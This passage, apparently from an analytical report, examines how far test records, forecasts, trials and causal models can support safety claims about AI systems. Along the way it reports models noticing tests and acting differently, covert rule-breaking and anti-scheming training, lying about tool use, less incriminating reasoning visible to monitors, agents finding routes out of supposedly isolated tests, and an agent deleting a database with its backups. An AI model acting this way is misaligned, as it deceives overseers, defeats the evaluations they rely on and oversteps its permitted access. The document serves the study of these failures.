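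Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which can make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of alignment. Apollo Research found in 2025 that GPT-5 reasoned about grading in 48% of samples and showed awareness of an alignment test in 14%. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo found awareness of testing in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Apollo as concluding that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

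None of these figures shows that awareness changes what a model does. A person who knows a colleague is watching may work as usual. To find out, researchers have to change the awareness and see whether the behaviour changes.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) describes an experiment that altered models' written reasoning about whether they were in a test. Covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, became less common when the reasoning expressed awareness of a test and more common when it didn't. This makes the paper's main result harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that anti-scheming training had cut covert actions about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% in its o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, but warned that better recognition of tests might have distorted the figures. The training may have made the models more honest, better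 at noticing tests, or both, and only greater honesty would reduce covert actions in use.

For its 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic identified and suppressed internal representations related to being in a test or an artificial scenario. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests, although the model still generally behaved better than its predecessors. Awareness of being tested therefore explained part of its good results, but apparently not all of them. In March 2026, OpenAI accepted that this awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests, citing o3 and Sonnet 4.5.

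Suppression could also mislead, because the company will deploy the unaltered network, and the suppressed representations may affect more than the model's belief that it is in a test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) checked the technique on a model they had trained to write programs in one style during tests and another in deployment, so they knew which style it should produce. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it use the deployment style even when a cue indicated a test. This is encouraging, though a model that learned to recognise tests by itself may represent them in a less accessible way.

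### When deployment changes the pattern

A record can also fail to predict outcomes because people react to the system that relies on it. Robert Lucas warned of this problem in economic policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), and economists call it the Lucas critique.

The usual example is the link between inflation and unemployment. In a simplified, invented economy,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

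with everything in percentage points. While people expect 2% inflation, unemployment is 5% in years when they are right and 4% in years when inflation reaches 4%. A government that reads only the record may decide to hold inflation at 4% to keep unemployment low. Once people expect 4%, unemployment returns to 5%. The equation was right throughout, but the record came from a period when expectations stayed the same.

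An agent's safety record has a similar weakness if it comes from a trial in which engineers read every command before it ran. A long run without accidents gives the engineers a good reason to stop reading the commands, and once they stop, the accidents they used to prevent will happen. Attackers will also adapt to the record. If 3,000 known attacks fail against an agent, people who want to misuse it will look for new attacks.

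Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) gave the problem a general form in *Performative Prediction*. Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model, and let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that arises after someone deploys a model with those settings. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on case z, then settings θ* are *performatively stable* when

θ* = argmin_θ E_{z ~ D(θ*)} ℓ(z; θ)

No other settings would do better than the deployed model's current ones on the cases its deployment produces, so retraining on those cases would leave the model unchanged.

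Suppose a data centre publishes a forecast of tomorrow's load, and customers move work to another day when the forecast is high, so the load is 90 − 0.5 × forecast. Each forecast repeats the previous day's load. Before the data centre published forecasts, the load was 90, so the first forecast is 90 and the actual load is 45. The next forecast is 45 and the load is 67.5, and the day after that the load is 56.25. Each of these forecasts is wrong for the day it predicts, but the loads approach the stable point of 60, where a forecast of 60 produces a load of 60.

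Retraining works here because customers react moderately. If they removed 1.5 units of load for every extra unit in the forecast, the errors would grow. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the error function is sufficiently well behaved and the distribution of cases doesn't shift too much when the model changes.

A model can reach a stable point, where retraining no longer changes its predictions, and still cause harm. Suppose a hospital treats all patients with a certain disease. Of those with a severe form, 30% survive with treatment and 10% without. Of the rest, 80% survive with treatment. The hospital installs an accurate model and stops treating anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 50%. Survival among severe cases falls from 30% to 10%, and if the hospital retrains the model, it will predict 10%. An audit would then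 find the predictions accurate, even though using the model caused a fifth of the severe patients to die. Similarly, if an agent doesn't try to repair servers that seem beyond repair, its records will show that such servers don't recover.

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can harm patients and still be good at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones after deployment. They also show that if a model's predicted probabilities are equally accurate before and after deployment, it hasn't changed outcomes and so is useless for deciding on treatment. A hospital that checks only whether predictions are still accurate could therefore approve a harmful model and reject a helpful one.

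Monitoring after release can reveal some of these changes, especially if it covers outcomes as well as predictions. Lee and colleagues found that at most a tenth of the studies they reviewed linked a claim to both monitoring and decisions about how to respond if the results changed.

### Tests drawn from real use

Drawing the tests from real conversations can answer much of this objection. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take a random sample of recent conversations with a current model and cut each one off after a user message. A new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is their forecast of the rate after release. Once the new model is released, they run the same check on its real replies to see how accurate the forecast was.

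In the earlier formula for a policy's effect, P(c), the frequency of each context, comes from the old conversations, and π(x | c), the behaviour in that context, comes from the new model. The method is partly an experiment because the evaluators change the model while holding the conversations fixed. They can use it to forecast what the new model will do, but not how that will affect the user.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, then revised the forecasts after its release but before looking at the results. Across 60 forecasts for three versions, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000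 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15.

Some forecasts were much better than others. These rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
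| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's forecast for calculator hacking, which means using a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search, was too low by a factor of 21. But the method was almost exactly right in predicting a threefold increase in lying about tools, which nobody could have inferred from the previous model's record.

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that forecasts from their simulation would beat a simple rule that assumes each rate stays the same as for the previous model. The data did not support this. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better than the simple rule's (p = 0.66). Of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation did better in 8. Developers most want to foresee these larger changes, but nobody knows before release which categories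 will have them.

The method also predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among changes of at least that size, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, while the usual tests were right in 7. It estimated rates more accurately too, but Williams and colleagues had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results, so they don't treat this as confirmation of their second hypothesis.

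To find the source of the errors, they reran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the rates seen in use. Most of the largest errors remained, so those errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This supports the assumption that users' requests stay similar from one model to the next, at least for a series of chatbots released a few months apart.

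Using real conversations also largely keeps models from recognizing that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones.

The accuracy of the forecasts depends on the source of the conversations. In a second set of forecasts, based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI had expected older public chats to be less representative, partly because people now use AI differently. Rates of misbehaviour also often varied more over time within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this.

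Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change the systems they work on. If an unreleased agent works on live servers, it may do the damage the evaluators want to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate each tool's responses, giving it the original record and a copy of the code. When another model was asked to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a response can look realistic and still be wrong about what a command would have done. The original record is also less helpful when the new agent does something the old one never did.

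OpenAI has since run such a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the checks relied on that reasoning, as those for misaligned behaviour did in the earlier study, some of the reduction could be due to missed cases. Six days after publication, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

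Test and deployment records still can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Imperfect checking also raises the upper limit that a sample can place on a failure's rate. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.4 in 100,000. They raised it to 2.9 in 100,000 because they assumed that their search might miss anything that occurred fewer than ten times and allowed for up to ten new kinds.

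Evaluators could sample more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correct for the extra sampling. This could measure much lower failure rates with the same number of replies, provided that old conversations can trigger the failure. For example, if a new model comes with a tool that no earlier model had, the record may not include the conversations in which the model misuses that tool.

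## How do predictions from records compare with the results of experiments?

OpenAI could check its forecasts of GPT-5.4's behaviour against the model's real replies after release. A forecast of an action's effect is harder to check, because whoever takes the action never sees what would have happened without it. Some researchers have addressed this problem by taking a randomised trial, setting aside its control group and trying to reproduce the trial's result from ordinary records.

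### A job training programme

In the mid-1970s, an American programme called the National Supported Work Demonstration offered people with very poor job prospects a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months. It chose among qualified applicants at random, so the difference in later earnings between those chosen and those not chosen estimates the programme's effect. *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) put the gain in yearly earnings at $851 for women on welfare and $886 for men, in 1982 dollars.

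He then ignored the control group and did what an economist without an experiment would do, which was to compare the trainees with people from two national surveys. For men, the raw comparison was hopeless. After the programme, male trainees earned about $15,600 a year less than the male heads of household in one survey, most of whom had been far better off from the start. So LaLonde adjusted for age, education, race, earlier earnings and the other recorded characteristics:

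| Comparison group | Estimated effect for women | Estimated effect for men |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment's own control group | $851 | $886 |
| Household heads in one survey, adjusted | $2,097 | −$1,228 |
| People in the other survey, adjusted | $1,041 | −$805 |

The survey estimates are imprecise, with standard errors between about $500 and $900. Even so, an official with only these estimates might well have closed a programme that was helping men.

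One way economists test a comparison group is to check whether its members earned as much as the trainees before the training began. If they did, the comparison looks fair. LaLonde found that this test could lead economists to accept a bad estimate or reject a good one. A comparison group of 118 women had nearly the same earlier earnings as the trainees and similar recorded characteristics, but using it overestimated the effect of training by about $2,100. Another method estimated an effect of $870 for women, $19 away from the experimental result, but few economists would have reported it because the two groups' earnings had differed by about $1,500 before the programme.

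The estimates tended to come closer for women than for men, and closer when the data included earnings from before the training.

Methods have improved since 1986, and Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reanalysed the data with a range of modern techniques. They concentrated on a subset of the men with two years of earlier earnings on record, for whom the experiment gives an effect of $1,794. Several techniques came close to that figure when the comparison group came from one survey, but estimates using the second survey ranged from $4 to $2,420. When Imbens and Xu kept only trainees and survey members who resembled each other, the estimates from the second survey agreed much more closely with one another but were all negative, while the experiment gave a gain of $306 for a matching sample. The samples had become so small that chance could explain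 the differences between these estimates and the experimental result.

Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, using the same techniques to estimate the programme's effect on earnings in 1975, before the training took place. The true effect is zero, but every technique gave a large loss with both surveys. The main estimates also adjusted for 1975 earnings, so this result doesn't prove that they were wrong. But a researcher without the experiment would have had little reason to trust the estimates that turned out to be right.

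Their other example, a study of how lottery prizes affect people's work, is more encouraging. The study had six years of earlier earnings for each player, and the placebo tests found no problems. Imbens and Xu regard estimates as highly credible in cases like this.

An accurate average can also hide large errors about individuals, which matter if an agent decides case by case. With the more favourable survey, one technique matched the average effect closely, but its estimates for individual trainees ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102. The experimental estimates ranged from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817. Limiting the comparison to similar people brought the two sets of estimates much closer together.

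### Advertising on Facebook

People mostly decided for themselves whether to look for training. On Facebook, software selects who sees an advertisement and favours people predicted to respond, much as the agent that sees severity favours servers that will recover anyway.

Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, studied 15 campaigns in which Facebook had randomly prevented some users from seeing the advertiser's ads. One retailer's campaign involved 25.5 million users. Of those who were eligible to see the ads, 0.045% bought something, compared with 0.033% of the control group. Only 37% of eligible users actually saw an ad, so the effect on those who did was

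(0.045 − 0.033) / 0.37 ≈ 0.033 percentage points

These users bought at a rate of 0.079%, so without the ads the rate would have been about 0.046%. The campaign therefore raised their purchases by roughly 73%.

Much of the difference in purchase rates between users who saw an ad and eligible users who didn't would have existed with no ads at all. An advertiser who had no control group and compared these two groups instead would therefore overestimate the ads' effect. The users who didn't see an ad bought at a rate of 0.025%, less than a third of the rate for those who did, so the ads would seem to have more than tripled purchases.

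Gordon and colleagues tried several ways of adjusting for differences between the two groups, using detailed data on who the users were and what they did on Facebook. In half of the campaigns, the estimated percentage increase was off by a factor of three whichever method they used. Most of the errors made advertising look more effective than it was, but some estimates were much too low.

Fifteen campaigns might have been an unlucky selection, or the methods might have been too simple. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 campaigns, more than 5,000 recorded features of each user, and deep learning models to make the adjustments. The table gives the median estimated increase for three kinds of outcome:

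| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning, which models both who sees an ad and who responds, did better than matching, but its median estimate for final steps was still nearly five times the trial's. Estimates were closer to the trial results for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They were also closer in larger campaigns and in those where a smaller share of eligible users saw the ads, which left more users who hadn't seen them for comparison.

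Gordon and colleagues think the main problem was the data. Facebook holds an automatic auction each time it has space for an ad, and the outcome depends on what its software predicts about that user at that moment. Platforms typically don't keep these details. The study had about 7.9 billion observations, but more observations of the same kind would not have supplied the missing details.

Estimates from records aren't always this bad. Researchers chose to study job training and targeted advertising partly because the people who get the treatment differ greatly from those who don't. In the invented company where operators decided by serial number, the raw recovery rates were right. A company that runs an AI agent can at least save everything the agent read before acting, although that isn't enough without overlap, meaning that similar cases were sometimes treated and sometimes not.

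### What AI assistance does for people

A benchmark score is also a record, since it reports how a model answered a set of questions. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., April 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 43.8% of a set of difficult questions about laboratory virology, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. Scores like these gave reason to expect that a novice with such a model would do much better in a laboratory than a novice without one.

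*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices to do laboratory work with language models or with the internet alone. Four of the 77 novices with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial can't measure the difference precisely. A rough 95% interval for the effect on completion runs from about ten percentage points worse to seven points better, which would include a doubling of the success rate. In an analysis they chose after the trial, Hong and colleagues also estimated that novices with language models succeeded about 1.4 times as often on a typical single task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. So the models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers,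 but they may have helped somewhat.

The trial showed that the benchmark was a weak basis for inferring how many novices would finish, though it didn't refute any particular number, since the benchmark was not a forecast. An accurate answer helps only a person who asks the right question, recognises a bad reply and has the manual skill to carry out the advice. Predicting what a system will do is therefore not enough to predict what will follow. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result doesn't show what later ones would do.

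In software, people's own impressions have been a poor guide. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* in July 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in large projects they knew well. For each task, a random draw determined whether they could use AI tools.

| | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
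|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

On average, a task that would take an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but the developers believed afterward that it had taken 48. The 95% interval for the measured slowdown was 2% to 39%. Economists and machine learning researchers had also expected AI to save time, and their forecasts were further off than the developers' own.

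The developers could finish the tasks and still get the direction of AI's effect wrong because each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it. Nobody experienced the comparison they were asked to estimate. The trial tested impressions from experience, so it doesn't show how well a careful statistical analysis of the developers' past work would have done.

METR began a new trial with more developers and newer tools in August 2025, and described its problems in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial now seemed to work 18% faster with AI, measured by time per task, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits seemed to work 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considered these results unreliable. Some developers refused to join because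 they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. Time per task was also hard to measure when developers ran several agents at once.

A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks where it would help. Suppose AI cuts the time for half of a developer's tasks by 40% and makes no difference to the rest, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The average saving is 20%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks where AI helps, the measured saving will be about 13%. Randomization still allows a fair comparison on the remaining tasks, but they no longer represent all the tasks the researchers wanted to study. METR thought this kind of selection had probably made its estimates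 of the speed-up too low.

### Choosing interventions that tell models apart

All these trials compare two options, but an evaluator may need predictions about many interventions without being able to try them all. In a September 2026 preprint, *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues ask whether trying some interventions can guarantee predictions about the others.

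The experiments use images of three handwritten digits, one of which acts as a pointer. A small pointer (0 to 4) selects the left digit, and a large one (5 to 9) selects the right. The label is 1 if the selected digit is large and 0 if it is small. In the training images, large digits are in reddish ink and small ones in greenish ink, so a network can get every label right without using the digits' shapes.

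Ordinary image classifiers trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when Khanzadeh and colleagues edited a single digit, the classifiers disagreed with the label based on shape in 26% of cases, because they had learned to use colour. When one digit in ten had a random colour, this rate fell to 3% with enough training images.

Suppose that an image shows a red 7 as the pointer, a green 2 on the left and a red 9 on the right. Three invented candidate models of the network all give the label 1 for this image, but they differ about what would happen if somebody changed the ink:

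| What the network reads | Original image | 7 turned green | 9 turned green |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shape of every digit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The ink of every digit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The ink of the pointer and the shape of the others | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The procedure starts with every candidate that fits the observations and repeats three steps:

- find a cheap intervention on which at least two of the remaining candidates disagree;
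- carry it out on the real system;
- discard the candidates that predicted a different result.

The evaluator stops testing when no permitted intervention within a chosen resource limit can distinguish between the remaining candidate models. If the evaluator turns the 7 green and the network still answers 1, only the shape model remains, and the evaluator can use it to predict the answer for a green 9 without testing one. If the network answers 0, two models remain that predict different answers for a green 9, so the evaluator has to test that too.

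Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that if the true mechanism is among the initial candidates, every candidate left at the end correctly predicts the result of every permitted intervention within the cost limit. The evaluator can tell when to stop without knowing the true mechanism, because the stopping rule depends only on whether the remaining candidates agree.

They also prove a limit for anyone who learns from observations alone. Let D(M, M′) be the share of permitted interventions on which models M and M′ give different results, and suppose that both fit the observations. Whatever model G the learner settles on,

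D(M, M′) ≤ D(G, M) + D(G, M′)

because wherever M and M′ differ, G must differ from at least one of them. So if the truth is whichever of the two is further from G, the learner will be wrong on a share of interventions at least half as large as D(M, M′). In the example, the shape model and the ink model disagree about both changes of colour. A learner who settles on the mixed model will be wrong about one of the two, whichever model is true, and no other choice has a better worst case.

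More images don't lower this limit if they contain only the same combinations of digits and ink. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that observations don't determine the effects of some interventions, and this result puts a minimum on the error.

To test the procedure, Khanzadeh and colleagues built 18 networks in which a single internal unit encodes each digit, and examined each network on ten images. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image and used about an eighth of the total resources required to try interventions at random. The candidates included the network's true mechanism for 96% of the images where it could have been included. For those images, every guarantee held when the researchers checked it against all the permitted interventions.

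Three of the networks were designed to make the procedure fail. In these, the part that chooses between the left and right digits read the pointer separately, so changing the unit that was meant to represent the pointer had no effect. Every candidate model included the assumption that this unit mattered. The procedure tests only points on which the candidates differ, so it did not test that assumption. When the researchers allowed changes to the unit and set a higher cost limit, 97% of runs ended in a false guarantee, with no sign of the error in the result.

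Trying more interventions at random after the procedure has finished can expose false guarantees. Twenty such tests exposed 69% of them. By the rule of three, it takes about 60 random tests to have a 95% chance of catching candidates that are wrong on 5% of interventions. The guarantee covers interventions that nobody has tried, but confidence in the list of candidates still has to come partly from random tests.

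Auditing a deployed agent this way would be much harder. Large networks spread information over many units, and nobody has a complete list of candidate models for them. Changing the colour of a digit is also easy and harmless, unlike many of an agent's possible actions.

### What trials leave open

Even a perfect trial measures an effect only for the people and conditions in it. In *Evidence-Based Policy*, reviewed by Weinberger (2014), Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie examine when a result carries over to another population. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, educating mothers made infants healthier. A similar programme in Bangladesh failed, and Cartwright and Hardie suggest this was because mothers-in-law controlled the family's food there. For a result to carry over, the cause must be able to play the same role in the new place, and the other conditions it needs must be present, as oxygen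 must be for Mackie's short circuit to start a fire.

Such a failure is easier to explain afterwards than to foresee. Weinberger points out that the Tamil Nadu result fits both "educate whoever controls the food" and "educate whoever looks after the child", which would mean educating different people in Bangladesh. He suggests measuring the intermediate steps through which a cause works. For the laboratory trial, that would mean finding out why the novices failed. Better models should help a good deal if the novices failed mostly because the models gave poor advice, but might help little if the novices' technique was clumsy.

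Effects can differ a lot even within one experiment. The job training programme raised men's earnings by $886 in LaLonde's sample and by $1,794 in the subset with longer earnings histories. METR's first trial involved experienced people working on projects they knew well, so its result may not apply to a beginner in unfamiliar code. Gordon and colleagues warn against applying their results to advertisers who chose not to run experiments, since they may differ in other ways.

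Trials of AI systems also go out of date quickly. A laboratory trial takes months to plan, run and analyse, and by then developers have usually released new models. Someone who applies the result to a newer model has to assume that the differences don't matter, or have some idea of how they do. Repeating the trial may not be simple, because METR found on its second attempt that the spread of AI tools had made it harder to find people willing to work without them.

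Some effects appear only when many people adopt a change. Smaller classes improved reading in Tennessee but not in California, which was short of teachers and classrooms. A school in a small trial can hire from a large pool of teachers, but when a whole state reduces class sizes, all its schools have to hire from that pool. The Facebook trials rely on the assumption that other advertisers don't change their bids in response to a single campaign. This is reasonable for a few weeks, but would be much less reasonable if every company changed its advertising at once. Tossing a coin for a month to decide whether to restart individual servers would likewise not reveal the effect of restarting hundreds together.

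Experiments can also miss small effects. The 15 Facebook campaigns each had between 2 million and 140 million users, but six of the 14 that measured purchases showed no statistically significant effect. A trial with a few hundred participants has little chance of detecting a rare harm.

Finally, some interventions are too dangerous to try. Hong and colleagues used tasks that stand in for hazardous work because it would be irresponsible to ask novices to attempt the real work. An evaluator can let an agent delete a copy of a database, but no customers depend on the copy. The procedure for choosing interventions has the same difficulty if its costs represent danger. Its guarantee covers only interventions within the cost limit. Beyond that limit, the remaining candidates can make different predictions about any action, including those that are most important to predict for a safety argument.

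## What must a safety argument built on a causal model show?

A causal model can predict the effects of actions that are too dangerous to try, so several groups of researchers want to base safety arguments on such models. A developer who does this has to give reasons for believing the model.

### Four proposals

Safety engineers already trace failures back to their causes. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, applies this practice to neural networks, with pedestrian detection in a self-driving car as his example. Gaps in the training data leave the network with weaknesses. Certain inputs expose these weaknesses and cause errors, which become dangerous failures if later checks don't catch them. If the network misses pedestrians because it generalises badly, engineers can balance the training data beforehand and compare the camera's results with those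 from other sensors on the road.

Burton writes the safety requirement as a contract. Whenever an input i satisfies the assumptions A, the system's output M(i) must satisfy the guarantee G:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)) for every input i

Since nobody can prove this for every possible view of a road, the developer settles for a probability:

P(G holds | A holds) ≥ AC

AC is the lowest acceptable probability, and the inputs are those the car will meet in use. Burton concedes that nobody can fully describe how often each will occur, so he combines measured failure rates with studies of the network's weaknesses, checks during operation and improvements to the design. Getting from this evidence to the contract still takes what he calls a "leap of faith", which the evidence should make as small as possible. His example is a table of errors, causes and remedies without measurements, so it shows how to organise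 the argument but not that the argument succeeds. He also leaves aside how to show that the assumptions hold on the road.

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) is mainly about those assumptions. Its models describe the conditions under which a system can operate safely, including its surroundings and internal state. Each model combines fixed rules, probabilities and causal links in a form that people can read and software can check. Engineers can use it to trace a hazard to its causes, derive requirements for the system's parts and decide what to monitor.

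Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains why a safety argument needs more than prediction. A model may learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor, but the safety argument must establish what happens to a particular vehicle when visibility gets worse. Human drivers often slow down in fog, so their collision rate in fog is a poor guide to the rate for a vehicle that doesn't. Zou and colleagues illustrate their method with hazard analysis and requirements for self-driving cars. These examples show that the method can produce requirements, but not that cars built to them have fewer accidents.

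Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want a number backed by proof or something close to it. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects mathematically;
- a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

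For the server agent, the specification might be that no command has more than a one-in-a-million chance of destroying data that has no backup. The world model would describe which commands affect which disks and where the backups are. Without it, the verifier could check which commands the agent issues but not what they do to the data, which is what the specification is about.

Each part can be more or less rigorous. A world model can be an unreadable neural network, a set of causal models audited by experts, or a simplification of physics proven to leave nothing out. Verification can range from improvised tests to a proof short enough for a person to follow. Dalrymple and colleagues accept as strong guarantees only proofs, reliable upper limits on the probability of failure, and searches that measure how much of the system's possible behaviour they have not yet covered.

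Parts of such an argument exist. Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and researchers have translated some simple programs into another language with a proof that both versions do the same thing. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a position paper, and it sketches the three parts in only a few lines each for its other examples, which include household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate.

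*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes having an AI system write the causal models. This "Scientist AI" would generate many causal theories to explain the data, weight them by plausibility and use them all to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. It would have no goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability was too high.

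Keeping several theories helps when the data don't settle which is right. Suppose two theories fit all the data. Under one, a clean-up command deletes only temporary files, and under the other it deletes the backups too. If the Scientist AI gives them equal weight, it will estimate a 50% chance of losing the backups and block the command. A system that settled on one theory might pick the first and allow the command.

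The system also needs starting weights for its theories, and data that fit both theories equally well will never change the odds between them. If it starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of the harmless theory, a guardrail that blocks anything with more than a 1% chance of harm will let the command through. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make the Scientist AI more accurate, but extra computing power can only bring its answers closer to what the theories and their starting weights imply. An experiment on a copy of the disk would distinguish the two theories.

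In 2025 the Scientist AI was a research plan. Its short-term version is a guardrail made by further training an existing language model to generate explanations, and its long-term version requires training a new kind of system from scratch. Research on world models in general also hasn't yet connected the quality of a model to the safety of the system that uses it. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate prediction alone doesn't establish safety, and describes what researchers would still need to measure to connect the two.

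### The premises

Whatever form the model takes, the argument it supports is roughly this:

1. The model includes every variable that matters to the harm in question.
2. Its arrows are right, and where it has no arrow there is no influence.
3. The mechanisms stay the same when the system acts.
4. The probabilities are known well enough.
5. The model's simplifications don't hide a route to harm.

Therefore, the probability of harm is no higher than the model implies.

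The conclusion must either hold for every action available to the system or come with a separate prediction of which actions it will take.

A model needs to include only what is relevant to the safety claim. If the claim is only that the agent won't destroy data, the model can ignore how quickly servers recover, but it must include where the backups are and who can delete them. The company can look for missing variables by working forwards from each possible fault and backwards from each accident, as Burton recommends. It should suspect that one is missing if cases that are identical in the model keep turning out differently, for instance if one operator's restarts succeed more often than another's for the same fault. An accident with a cause outside the model would confirm that a variable is missing. A variable that never changed during the tests is harder to notice, because it hasn't yet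 made outcomes differ.

### Missing arrows

Two sets of incidents that came to light in July 2026, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, show what can happen when a causal model omits an arrow that should be there. The companies were evaluating AI agents in tests that were supposed to have no route to outside systems but did have one.

In a causal graph, isolation means that no chain of arrows leads from the agent's actions to anything outside. For every action a, it follows that

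P(outside harm | do(a)) = P(outside harm)

The premise that isolation leaves an agent no route to causing harm is attractive because it holds whatever the agent decides to do. An evaluator who is sure of it can test an agent whose behaviour nobody can predict, and that unpredictability is often the reason for the test. But if a route exists, the argument puts no limit on the harm. The evaluator would then need to know how likely the agent was to find and use the route, and an argument based on isolation includes no estimate of that likelihood.

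A long record of tests without an escape is weak evidence of isolation, because a leaky test produces the same record as a sealed one if no agent looks for a way out. A more capable agent, or one with a different task, could be the first to find one. It's better to have people try to reach a harmless outside machine from inside the test, and to repeat this whenever the set-up changes. If they succeed, the premise that the test is isolated is false, but if they fail, someone more skilful might still succeed. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. Physically disconnecting the machines supports the premise better than either kind of test, because the premise then rests on how the equipment works.

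The deletion at PocketOS fits the same pattern. Anyone who counted on the backups to limit the damage was assuming the agent couldn't reach them, but the founder says it deleted them along with the database.

Safety arguments also leave out arrows when they count on two safeguards failing independently. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation, in which two components that each fail once in n cases fail together once in n². Suppose that a car's camera and radar each miss 1% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both sensors will miss one pedestrian in 10,000. But suppose that all the misses happen in heavy rain, which is present for 2% of pedestrians, and that each sensor then misses half of them:

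P(both miss) = 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005

That is one pedestrian in 200, fifty times as many. Separate tests of the two sensors would find a 1% miss rate for each in both cases. Testing both sensors on the same pedestrians would expose the mistake, provided some of the tests took place in the rain.

### Mechanisms, numbers and simplifications

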